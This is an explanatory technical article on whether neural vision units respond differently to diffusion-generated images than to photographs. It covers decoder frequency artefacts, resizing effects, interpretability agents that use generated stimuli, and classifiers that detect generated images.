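# Whether vision units respond to diffusion-generated images as they do to natural photographs

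## Generated images as test stimuli for vision units

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs information about it, such as a label, a box around each pedestrian, or a list of numbers that other software can compare. The image passes through a stack of layers, and researchers who study how the model works usually divide a layer into units. A unit is one measured element of the model, which can be a neuron, a channel (the map of values that a single filter produces), or a feature that a separate, smaller model has learned to extract from the layer. Each unit has one value for a given image, called its activation. If the unit produces a map, its activation is the average over the map's positions.

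*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), for example, used edited images to test the label it gave a neuron in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. This version of ResNet50 was trained to recognise scenes using photographs in the Places365 dataset. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 channels, each a 7-by-7 grid of values for an input of the usual size, and the network averages each grid into one number. *LINE* labelled neuron 1564, one of these averaged channels, "volcano". The test used a generative model to remove the volcano from scenes that contained one while keeping the rest of the scene. The neuron's activation dropped to nearly zero.

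In that test, the unaltered scenes are photographs but the altered ones came from an image generator, so a neuron's activation could also change because it responds to features the generator introduced. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, noting that the edits sometimes leave artefacts and that a failed test may then reflect either the artefacts or a wrong label. Faint artefacts are unlikely to explain the drop for neuron 1564 because it is so large, but they could plausibly explain a drop of a fifth or a third.

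Researchers accept the risk of using generated images because photo collections lack some of the images their tests need. Testing whether a unit responds to bow ties or to whoever is wearing them requires images of bow ties on children, on pets and on their own, and no photo archive has the full set. A text-to-image model can generate it in minutes. But the goal is usually to learn how the network behaves on photographs, so the results are useful only if the unit responds to a generated bow tie as it would to a photographed one.

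### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators in this research descend from one design. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the costly part of image generation out of pixel space and into the compressed space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that work in opposite directions. The encoder E shrinks an image x to a small grid of numbers, the latent E(x). The decoder D expands a latent back into pixels, and training pushes D(E(x)) towards x. Stable Diffusion is the best-known model of this kind, and *BoxDiff* (2023) gives a compact account of how it gets from a prompt to a picture:

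1. A text encoder, taken from a model called CLIP that learned to match images with captions, turns the prompt into vectors.
2. The program draws a latent of pure random noise.
3. A denoising network removes the noise a little at a time over many steps, with the text vectors steering it. In training, this network learned to predict the noise that the trainers had mixed into the latents of real images.
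4. The decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

Newer generators keep this outline. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) changes the rule for getting from noise to latent and combines several text encoders, but the model still works on latents and needs a decoder at the end.

These steps leave different kinds of marks. The text encoder does not produce pixels, so its errors appear as wrong content, such as a missing object or a colour on the wrong object. The denoising network determines the layout and much of the texture. The decoder is the most suspect step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it turns a latent of 16,384 values into a 512-by-512 colour image of 786,432 values, or 48 pixel values for each latent value. Some of the fine detail therefore comes from the decoder itself, whatever the prompt. Even a photograph picks up these marks when it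 is encoded and decoded with no generation in between. Researchers measure such marks in an image's power spectrum, or as a fingerprint shared by the images of one generator.

### Three reasons for a different activation

Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 on a photograph of a volcano and 6 on a generated one.

A unit may respond differently to a generated image and a photograph because the two show different things. A generated volcano, for example, may be smaller than the photographed one or lack the smoke that the unit responds to. This content mismatch can be systematic. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) noticed that their text-to-image model almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for a person wearing a tie. Using those images to measure a unit's response to ties would mostly measure its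 response to men wearing ties.

The files may also differ in ways unrelated to generation. The photographs in ImageNet, the standard training set for classifiers, are JPEG files of many shapes and sizes. A generator typically returns a square of 512 or 1,024 pixels a side, and many people save it without lossy compression. Before either image reaches the network, software shrinks it to a few hundred pixels a side, which smooths a large image more than a small one. JPEG compression removes fine detail and adds faint edges between blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A unit sensitive to any of these differences would respond differently to the two sets even if the generator reproduced the look of natural photographs perfectly.

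Once photographs and generated images match in content and in how their files were saved and resized, the remaining differences are traces left by the denoising network and the decoder. Only a unit's response to these traces counts as a response to the image's origin. A better prompt can fix a content mismatch, and saving and resizing all images the same way can remove file differences, but the traces remain as long as the stimuli come from that generator. A study that compares raw activations on photographs and generated images without controlling for content or files measures the combined effect of content, file differences and generation traces.

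### Offset, gain change and reordering

The size of the difference in activation matters less than how it varies with image content. The invented numbers below show one unit's mean activation on four kinds of content, for photographs and for three hypothetical sets of generated images.

| Content | Photographs | Generated: offset of +2 | Generated: gain of 0.5 | Generated: reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
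| Volcano | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Mountain | 5 | 7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Bonfire | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Beach | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

An offset adds the same amount to the unit's activation on every generated image, and a gain change multiplies every activation by the same factor. If a(c) is the unit's activation on photographs of content c, its activation on generated images of c is then g·a(c) + b, where g is the gain and b is the offset. Any positive g keeps the contents in the same order. No b and positive g can produce the last column, because the content that activates the unit most has changed.

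An offset or a gain change doesn't alter the unit's label, because the volcano still has the highest value in the column, but a reordering changes the label to "mountain". Claims about margins are less robust. On photographs the volcano leads the mountain by 3, and the offset preserves that lead, but the gain change halves it. Thresholds carried over from photographs are the least robust. If the unit counts as active above 6, the offset makes it active on mountains, and the gain change makes it inactive on everything, including volcanoes.

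Much also depends on the control images, the pictures without the concept that serve as a baseline. A common score takes the mean activation on concept images, m₁, subtracts the mean on controls, m₀, and divides by the standard deviation of the controls, s. If both sets are generated, and the same b and g apply to every image, the score is

(g·m₁ + b − g·m₀ − b) / (g·s) = (m₁ − m₀) / s,

which is exactly its value on photographs. If the concept images are generated and the controls are photographs, the score becomes (g·m₁ + b − m₀) / s, and nothing cancels. A large enough offset would then make the unit look like a detector of any concept whatsoever.

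Real units don't follow the formula exactly. For example, the channels in ResNet50's last hidden layer cannot fall below zero. An offset of −4 applied before that limit would leave the volcano at 4 and the mountain at 1, but would set both bonfire and beach to zero. The unit would keep its label, but its responses would no longer show the order of bonfire and beach.

### Tools that rely on generated images

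This matters because generated images are now built into the tools that automatically write descriptions of units. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, a vision-language model that investigates a unit by writing and running small Python programs. It can fetch the ImageNet photographs that excite the unit most, generate new images from its own prompts, and edit images to test whether a feature is necessary for the response. The project page shows it probing a tennis-ball neuron with generated images.

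MAIA often begins with photographs before moving on to generated images, and it is instructed to revise its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. If generated images lowered activations across the board, images that fit the correct hypothesis would still produce lower activations than the photographs, and MAIA's instructions would not allow it to adopt that hypothesis. If generated images raised activations across the board, almost any of them would seem to justify a new hypothesis. MAIA already sometimes stops testing when one generated image produces a higher activation than the photographs, and describes that image alone, as it did with an underwater scene.

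Its successor SAIA, the agent that Li and colleagues built, tests a model's output scores instead of hidden units, to find which attributes of a picture raise the score for a concept, such as a classroom behind a teacher. To check a conclusion, SAIA has ten images generated that show the concept with the attribute and ten without it, then compares the mean scores. An offset cancels in that comparison, but a gain change does not. Because SAIA accepts the conclusion only if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold, a gain well below 1 would lead it to discard correct findings and keep searching. When the check fails, SAIA reviews the twenty generated images alongside ten high-scoring photographs, with all thirty graded high, moderate or low. An offset can also mislead it in this review, although its instructions include noting systematic differences between the synthetic images and the photographs.

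SAIA handles images with the wrong content fairly well. When Li and colleagues replaced half of its prompts with empty ones, so that the generator returned unrelated pictures, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. But while an agent can detect wrong content by looking at an image, it can't detect traces of generation that are too faint to see.

Li and colleagues also checked five of SAIA's findings on photographs, which they sorted by whether the attribute was present. Three findings concern CLIP and two concern YOLOv8, an object detector. The table gives mean scores with and without the attribute.

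| Concept | Model | Generated images, with / without | Photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The attribute raises the score in all ten comparisons, which supports the findings themselves, but the size of the effect differs between generated images and photographs. For wine glasses, it shrinks from 0.06 on generated images to 0.01 on photographs, and the smaller effect may not be real, since the means are reported without a measure of spread. For bikers, it grows from 0.03 to 0.15. The data cannot establish that these are changes in gain, because there are only two means per concept, and some combination of gain and offset fits any pair that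 keeps its order. The photographs were also not matched to the generated images in content. For example, a photographed pedestrian away from a crosswalk may be farther from the camera.

LINE, the method behind the volcano label, depends on its generator more heavily than either agent does. It starts with photographs, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and keeps the five class names with the highest activations plus five random ones. It then scores those ten again on generated images. In each round that follows, a language model uses the list of scores to propose new concepts, and Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of each. A concept's score is the mean activation over its five images. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, the concept with the highest score becomes the label.

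Every competing concept is scored on generated images, so shifting all the scores equally or multiplying them by the same positive factor would not change which concept ranks first. A change in the concepts' order could demote the right label when the scores from generated images replace the initial ones. It could also promote a concept that the search had not tested on photographs. On average, the language model proposed a quarter of LINE's final labels. For neuron 1255, it proposed "weightlifting", which overtook "pool table", one of the neuron's starting labels, on generated images. With five pictures per concept, chance alone could also swap two close candidates.

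Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the generator. When they ran the search with FLUX.1 instead, the labels scored lower on CoSy, a benchmark that grades descriptions using images from Stable Diffusion XL. The two versions did about equally well on a second test, which used no generated images and instead correlated each neuron's activations across a dataset with a vision-language model's ratings of how well each image fitted the label. So part of a good benchmark score comes from using the same generator for searching and grading. The experiment cannot show whether the units respond to traces left by that generator or to the particular way it depicts a concept. The second test suggests that the labels hold up about as well on other images with either generator, though both versions could be making the same mistakes.

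In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build classifiers whose predictions pass through a few dozen learned features. They propose naming those features with a MAIA-style agent that can generate or edit images to check, for example, whether a feature tracks colour or shape, and they want a human to review the names. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's generated evidence would be misled by any errors in it. A wrong name matters more here than in a catalogue of neurons, because people are meant to use the features to inspect and correct the classifier.

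### Out of distribution, for which model and which unit

Whether generated stimuli are out of distribution, as critics often say, depends on the model, because the term means that the images come from a source whose statistics differ from those of the model's training images. ImageNet classifiers learned from photographs that predate diffusion models. MIT CSAIL also tried MAIA on a network that had learned from Spawrious, a collection of generated pictures of four dog breeds against various backgrounds, and for that network photographs of dogs are the unfamiliar images. For many recent models, nobody outside the developer can tell whether generated images are out of distribution. For example, the training set of DINOv3, one of the models on which Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated LINE, is not public, and a large web collection may well contain generated images.

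The content of an image can also be out of distribution, sometimes by design. A horse with antelope horns is unlike anything in ImageNet, whether the image is generated or is a photograph of a real horse with horns attached.

Whether responses differ depends on the unit as much as on the model. Each unit reduces an image to one number, so two sets of images can differ plainly in their pixels and still give the same activations. An early-layer channel that responds to fine grain might shift on every generated image, while a channel near the output of the same network that responds to volcanoes might not shift at all if the later layers have averaged the grain away. Equal averages also don't show that a single unit responds to both sets in the same way. In the invented table, adding 1 to every value in the reordering column would bring its mean to 4.5, close to the 4.25 for photographs, but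 the unit would still respond most strongly to mountains.

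## Frequency, texture and fingerprints in diffusion images

Most traces of generation are too faint to see, but they can show up in an image's power spectrum, which gives the amount of contrast at each scale from coarse to fine.

Any greyscale image is a sum of waves of brightness. The Fourier transform finds the amplitude X(k, l) of the wave that completes k cycles across the image and l cycles down it, and the wave's power is the squared amplitude. The power spectrum of a set of I images is the average

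S(k, l) = (1/I) Σ |Xᵢ(k, l)|².

Low frequencies hold broad changes such as the step from sky to ground, and high frequencies hold hair, grass and grain. A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, so an image 256 pixels wide can hold at most 128 cycles across, a limit called the Nyquist frequency.

Photographs have regular spectra, with average power falling roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023, *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*). Doubling the frequency quarters the power, so a wave with 128 cycles has about a thousandth of the power of a wave with 4. An error in fine detail can therefore be tiny in absolute terms but large relative to a photograph's power at that frequency.

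### Extracting a fingerprint

Forensic analysts can match a photograph to a camera because each sensor adds the same faint noise pattern to every picture it takes. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, applied the same procedure to generators:

1. Run a denoising filter f on an image Xᵢ. The output f(Xᵢ) is an estimate of the scene.
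2. Subtract the estimate from the image, which leaves a residual Rᵢ = Xᵢ − f(Xᵢ).
3. Average the residuals of 1,000 images from one generator to get the fingerprint, F̂ = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ.
4. Take the Fourier transform of F̂ and plot its amplitude. A pattern that repeats at regular intervals appears as bright, isolated peaks.

The method assumes that each residual is the sum of a fixed pattern F and a random part that differs from image to image. Averaging 1,000 residuals leaves F unchanged and shrinks the random part by a factor of √1000, or about 32. If F is a tenth as strong as the random part in one image, it is about three times as strong as the random part in the average.

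All the generative adversarial networks (GANs, an older family of generators) showed strong peaks, as did the diffusion models GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and its descendant Stable Diffusion. The peaks were much weaker for ADM and DALL·E 2. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues extended the survey to newer generators and found artefacts in all of them. Some had weaker peaks, but their residuals still showed regular patterns in how strongly pixels a fixed distance apart vary together.

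The order of averaging and the Fourier transform affects how clear the peaks look. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, transformed each filtered image before averaging the amplitudes, and saw only a very subtle grid for Stable Diffusion. Averaging amplitudes can reveal a pattern even if its position varies between images, but the random parts no longer cancel and leave a background that can hide weak peaks. This may be why the two groups describe the same generator so differently.

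### Why upsampling leaves peaks

The spacing of the peaks suggests that the decoder causes them. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues compared three versions of Latent Diffusion. In two of them, the decoder enlarged each side of the latent by a factor of 4, and the peaks fell at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel. In the third, the factor was 8 and the peaks fell at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. The training data is probably not the cause of the spacing, because the first two versions had the same spacing even though one was trained on ImageNet and the other on celebrity faces.

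Enlarging an image can produce a regular pattern. Suppose the correct brightness of a flat patch is 4 everywhere. One way to double its width is to insert zeros, giving 4, 0, 4, 0, and then replace each zero with 0.5 times the sum of its two neighbours, which restores 4, 4, 4, 4. If training leaves the weight at 0.45 instead of 0.5, the row becomes 4, 3.6, 4, 3.6. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so the ripple covers the whole picture. Three doublings with errors of this kind give a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels. The waves that make up this pattern each complete a whole number of cycles in 8 pixels, which is why the peaks appear at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. Real decoders may fill in pixels differently, but a pixel's position relative to the coarse grid can still affect its value.

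Upsampling can't fully explain the peaks, because ADM also upsamples inside its denoising network and has only weak ones. GLIDE has strong peaks even though it works directly on pixels, without a latent decoder. Ricker and colleagues point to another possible cause in Latent Diffusion, whose autoencoder was trained partly by competing against a second network that tried to tell its output from real images. Some earlier research on GANs had traced spectral errors to this kind of network, but researchers have not settled the question.

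A grid with a period of 8 pixels can also come from the training photographs, because JPEG compresses images in 8-by-8 blocks. These blocks have the same period as the grid left by a decoder that upsamples by a factor of 8. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues found JPEG's pattern in bedroom images generated by ADM and Latent Diffusion. The training set, LSUN Bedroom, consisted entirely of JPEG files saved at quality 75, and the models had learned to reproduce the compression marks. When the same architectures were trained on ImageNet, where the marks are barely visible, the generated images did not have them.

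### Conflicting results on fine detail

Besides narrow peaks, a generator's images may have too much or too little power across a wide range of frequencies, and studies disagree about which.

In their main comparison, Ricker and colleagues used 10,000 images from each of five diffusion models trained on LSUN Bedroom. Images from the four models that denoise pixels directly had almost no grid and too little power towards the high frequencies. Images from the fifth, Latent Diffusion, had a visible grid and a rise in power at the highest frequencies, as GAN images do.

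Ricker and colleagues traced the shortage of fine detail to the final steps of generation. For each step of ADM's denoising, they calculated S_fake/S_real − 1, which is zero when generated images and photographs have equal power and negative when generated images have less. The spectrum came closest to that of photographs about 10 steps before the end of a 1,000-step run, while the picture was still visibly noisy. The remaining steps removed too much high-frequency power. The researchers suspect this happens because the training objective gives less weight to the final steps, where fine detail forms, than a strict likelihood objective would. Generating with more steps reduced the shortage.

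Stable Diffusion showed the reverse, with generated images having more power than photographs at every frequency. But the two sets differed in content. The generated images came from user-written prompts in DiffusionDB, and the photographs came from LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection filtered for visual appeal. Ricker and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain the gap. They also cut a 256-pixel square from the centre of each image. A square that size covers a quarter of a 512-pixel generated image but only a small, often smooth, part of a large photograph.

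Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, compared generated images with photographs of the same classes, using spectra averaged over 1,000 images. They found that generated images are close to photographs at low frequencies and differ increasingly at higher ones, usually because they are too smooth. The curve they fitted to the gap in log power grows about tenfold between frequencies of 0.1 and 0.5 on their scale. It shows only the size of the gap, so too much fine detail would produce the same curve as too little.

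Liu, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained three diffusion models, on faces or on ImageNet, and compared 20,000 generated images per model with the training images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two spectra have the same shape. The similarity exceeded 0.95 for every spectral measure except the fine bands of a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and layers of detail. In one fine band, it was 0.73 for a model trained on faces and 0.76 for one trained on ImageNet.

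| Study | Generated images | Photographs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricker and colleagues | Bedrooms, from models that work on pixels | The bedrooms used for training | Too little fine detail |
| Ricker and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, from users' prompts | An unrelated web collection | Too much power at all frequencies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several diffusion models | The same classes | A gap that grows towards fine detail |
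| Liu and colleagues | Models the researchers trained | The images used for training | A close match except in fine wavelet bands |

The last two findings are compatible because the measures weight fine detail differently. A difference in log power depends on the ratio between two spectra, so a halving counts equally at every frequency. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest values, which in natural images are at coarse frequencies. If amplitude falls as 1/f out to 128 cycles, halving the amplitude of every wave above 64 cycles would still leave a cosine similarity of about 0.98. A score above 0.95 therefore allows a considerable loss of fine detail. The fine wavelet bands, where coarse frequencies cannot dominate, do show a mismatch.

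The results also depend on which photographs are used for comparison. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues compared generated images only with photographs from the generator's own training set. The photographs followed the expected power law almost exactly, and the generated images usually had less power at intermediate frequencies. The exception was FFHQ, a collection of faces, where some generators came close to the real spectrum. Resizing had already smoothed those photographs, which made them easier to match. Liu and colleagues used the same collection for two of their three models, though their ImageNet model scored nearly as well.

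Stable Diffusion's excess at every frequency is therefore probably due in part to differences between the sets of images compared. Its decoder may also contribute, because Liu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder adds strong frequency artefacts. They caution that the close match they found may not extend to text-to-image models.

Neither explanation accounts for Ricker and colleagues' finding that images from ADM trained on ImageNet had too much fine detail, although the same architecture trained on bedrooms had produced too little. They suggest that the difference may come from the number of generation steps, which was 250 for ImageNet and 1,000 for bedrooms. But in their own test, using fewer steps made the shortage of fine detail worse, so the lower step count should have reduced fine detail in the ImageNet images. Without measuring a generator's images, it isn't safe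 to assume that they have too little fine detail rather than too much.

### Separating texture from structure

Spectra don't show whether the altered detail matters to a vision model. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* by training classifiers on generated images and testing them on photographs. For 200 ImageNet classes, they generated 500 images per class with each of thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, shrank the images to 256 pixels, and trained a ResNet50 on each set. The table gives accuracy for some of the generators when the prompt was only the class name.

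| Training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on new images from the same generator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

To find the cause, Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated the training on altered images. They isolated texture with BagNet, a classifier that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so can't use the shape of a whole object. They isolated structure by converting every image to a depth map, which records how far away each surface is and discards colour and texture. They also filtered the images to keep only coarse or only fine frequencies, with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8 of the Nyquist frequency. (Their methods section swaps the definitions,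 labelling the coarse band "high-pass".) In every case they trained a matching classifier on photographs for comparison.

Generated images came closest to photographs in structure. The gap between training on generated images and training on photographs was smaller with depth maps than with ordinary images, and larger with small patches. With filtered images, the gap was larger for fine frequencies than for coarse ones. Replacing class names with detailed captions, written by a language model that had seen the real training photographs, considerably improved structure and coarse frequencies but had little effect on texture or fine frequencies.

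Their most direct evidence on the decoder comes from encoding and decoding the training photographs with the autoencoder, without generating any new images. They trained a ResNet50 on the decoded photographs and tested it on untouched ones.

| Autoencoder | All frequencies (%) | Fine only (%) | Coarse only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
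| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| FLUX | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The content of the photographs stays the same in this test, so the autoencoder must cause the loss of about 14 points on fine frequencies. The three autoencoders do almost equally badly, even though their models span two years of development.

A round trip through the FLUX autoencoder lowers accuracy by 2.4 points on unfiltered images, but training on pictures from FLUX.1-dev lowers it by 53.7, so most of the loss in the first table must arise before decoding. Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of it to a lack of variety, because newer models prompted with only a class name tend to return similar, neatly centred pictures. The last column of the table supports this explanation, since a classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognises almost every new picture from Qwen-Image but hardly any photographs.

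All of these figures measure how useful images are for training, not how an existing unit responds to them. A network trained on near-identical images of volcanoes would learn little about volcanoes in general, yet each image could excite a volcano unit exactly as a photograph does. The damage to fine detail is more relevant because it is present in each image. But a lower score on fine frequencies means that a classifier trained on the generated images learned something that transferred badly. A classifier trained on photographs may rely on other features and ignore the altered ones.

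### What survives resizing

ResNet50 usually takes a 224-pixel square cropped from an image that has been shrunk to 256 pixels on its shorter side. Shrinking removes high frequencies, and one can calculate which parts of a decoder's grid pattern can remain.

A grid that repeats every 8 pixels completes 64 cycles across a 512-pixel image and 128 across a 1,024-pixel one. The other peaks in its spectrum are at two, three and four times the grid's base frequency.

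| Period of the wave in the generated image | Cycles across 512 pixels | Cycles across 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 64 | 128 |
| 4 pixels | 128 | 256 |
| 2⅔ pixels | 192 | 384 |
| 2 pixels | 256 | 512 |

An image 256 pixels wide can hold at most 128 cycles across its width. Reducing a 512-pixel original to this size keeps the main wave, at 64 cycles, below the limit, puts the wave at 128 cycles at the limit, and loses the other two. With a 1,024-pixel original, only the main wave can remain, and it is at the limit.

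Good resizing software averages neighbouring pixels before discarding any, which weakens waves near the limit as well as those above it. With standard bilinear resizing that includes this smoothing, the main wave keeps about 79% of its amplitude when a 512-pixel image shrinks to 256 pixels. When a 1,024-pixel image shrinks to 256, the wave keeps at most 39%, and it may vanish if the new pixels fall midway between its peaks and troughs. Cropping the result to 224 pixels does not affect the wave further, because it removes the edges of the picture without changing the spacing of the pattern. Shrinking straight to 224 pixels lowers the limit to 112 cycles, which is too low to represent the 128-cycle wave.

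How much of the fingerprint reaches the classifier therefore depends heavily on the size of the generated image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 typically works at 512 pixels, so its main grid wave reaches the classifier almost intact, with a period of 4 pixels. Stable Diffusion XL, which LINE used to label neurons, normally works at 1,024 pixels, and careful resizing removes most of its grid. The 256-pixel images that Ricker and colleagues studied need no shrinking before the crop, so all the spectral errors in them reach the classifier.

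In the filtering experiment, the fine band above 0.8 of the limit starts at about 102 cycles for a 256-pixel image. In a 512-pixel original, waves of 102 to 128 cycles are in the middle of the frequency range. Resizing would have removed the finest detail in the generated files, so that detail can't be the only cause of the poor results on this band.

Resizing without smoothing causes aliasing, in which waves too fine for the smaller image become coarser instead of being removed. This happens when software shrinks a 512-pixel image by keeping every second pixel. The wave at 256 cycles alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so the software might keep only the light pixels and brighten the whole picture slightly. The wave at 192 cycles becomes one of 256 − 192 = 64 cycles and adds to the main grid wave or partly cancels it.

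Less convenient resizing ratios produce patterns that the original didn't contain. If software shrinks a 1,024-pixel generated image to 224 pixels by picking pixels at regular intervals, a ripple with a period of 4 pixels (256 cycles across the image) becomes one with a period of 7 pixels (256 − 224 = 32 cycles) in the classifier's input. Bilinear resizing without smoothing reduces the problem only a little, because it blends just the nearest pixels and skips most of the others.

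Photographs also alias when they are shrunk without smoothing, so the fine detail of grass or fabric shows up as false, coarser texture. If generated images have less fine detail, they gain less of this false texture. That difference, which smoothing would have removed, can then affect even units that respond only to fairly coarse patterns.

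## Classifiers that tell generated images from photographs

If generated images carry traces of their origin, a neural network should be able to learn to recognise those images. To build such a detector, researchers train an ordinary image classifier on labelled photographs and generated images. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and reliably higher accuracy means that the images contain some information about which group they belong to. That information may have nothing to do with generation, and a unit in another network may not respond to it.

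### High accuracy despite a low FID

In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared images from several diffusion models with the photographs those models were trained on, so both groups covered the same subjects. For ImageNet, they trained each classifier on 100,000 photographs and 100,000 generated images and tested it on 50,000 of each. They also used CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide. As a check, they trained classifiers to separate two batches of images from the same generator, and accuracy stayed between 50% and 51%.

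| Photographs | Generator | FID | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-S (%) | ConvNeXt-T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | U-ViT | 3.11 | 99.92 | 98.04 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM | 1.79 | 96.25 | 89.38 | 98.43 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | U-ViT-H/2 | 2.29 | 99.95 | 98.06 | 99.89 |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 99.73 | 95.15 | 86.44 |

Eight of the twelve classifier results exceed 98%. (The researchers used a faster sampling method, which raised U-ViT's FID to 3.65.) Nineteen graduate students with machine-learning experience did much worse than the classifiers at telling ImageNet photographs from U-ViT-H/2's images. A ResNet-50 also distinguished COCO photographs from the images of text-to-image models, naming the right one of four sources (COCO, Stable Diffusion XL and two other models) in 93% of cases.

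All four generators in the table have a low FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, the usual measure of how closely generated images match photographs. FID compares the activations of one network's units. The standard version runs both sets of images through an ImageNet classifier called Inception and records the 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer. If μₚ and Σₚ are the mean and covariance of those activations on photographs, and μ_g and Σ_g are the same quantities on generated images, then

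FID = ‖μₚ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σₚ + Σ_g − 2(ΣₚΣ_g)^½).

The first term compares the units' average activations. The second compares how much the units vary and how they vary together.

A classifier can separate two sets of images perfectly even when their FID is zero. Inception may discard the pattern that distinguishes the sets before its last hidden layer, or its units may respond to the pattern in a way that leaves the means and covariances of their activations unchanged. Suppose a unit's activations on photographs follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, but its activations on generated images are always exactly 4 or 6, equally often. The mean and standard deviation are the same for both sets, but a classifier can separate them by checking whether the activation is exactly 4 or 6.

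FID also doesn't scale a shift in a unit's mean response by the unit's normal variation. If a unit has a standard deviation of 0.01 and its mean moves by 0.1, the shift adds only 0.01 to the FID, although the unit's responses to the two image sets are ten standard deviations apart and barely overlap.

A classifier's accuracy puts a floor under the difference between the two distributions. With equal groups, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. An accuracy of 99.95% therefore implies a T of at least 0.999. You and colleagues make a similar link through the training loss, which for the best classifier equals log 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance. (Their equation has the signs reversed.)

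Classifiers can find it easier to tell apart images from two models with similar FIDs than images from two models with different FIDs. EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL, the smallest and largest models in one family, have FIDs of 2.91 and 1.81, but classifiers told their images apart with only 57% to 75% accuracy. U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 have FIDs of 2.29 and 2.27, and a ResNet-50 told their images apart with 99.66% accuracy.

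A low FID is still useful evidence about units. Neither term in the formula can be negative, so an FID of 2.29 limits the sum of the squared shifts in mean activation to 2.29. Across 2,048 units, that is a root-mean-square shift of at most about 0.03, though a single unit could shift by as much as 1.5 if the others did not shift at all. Each mean also covers all kinds of content, so it can hide a change in which kinds a unit responds to most strongly.

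The information that distinguishes generated images from photographs is spread across the image. A ResNet-50 that saw only the central 16-by-16-pixel patch separated U-ViT-H/2's images from photographs with 99.78% accuracy. Filtering reduced accuracy substantially only when it removed all frequencies above about 10 cycles per image. The classifier performed well on the band from 10 to 30 cycles per image, which is coarse enough to survive ordinary resizing.

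### Texture, composition and style in four generators

The differences extend well beyond fine detail. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to tell apart images from four recent generators: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. Each generator made four images per prompt from the same set of prompts, one for each ImageNet class. The researchers trained the classifier on 800 classes and tested it on the other 200. It identified the generator every time, compared with 25% for guessing. People choosing between two generators were right 63% of the time, or 72% if told to compare style, texture and background.

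The classifier still recognised more than 99.7% of FLUX.2's images when the researchers changed the number of generation steps or how strongly the prompt guided the result.

To see which cues are sufficient, Peng and colleagues trained separate classifiers on reduced versions of the images.

| Input to the classifier | Kind of cue | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 38 texture statistics | Low-level | 99.8 |
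| 21 frequency statistics | Low-level | 99.7 |
| 60 colour statistics | Low-level | 93.3 |
| Albedo map (surface colour without lighting) | Surface appearance | 99.8 |
| Depth map | Composition | 87.7 |
| Outline of the main object | Composition | 59.5 |
| Captions describing the style | Style | 65.6–68.8 |
| Captions describing the background | Choice of setting | 70.9–71.8 |

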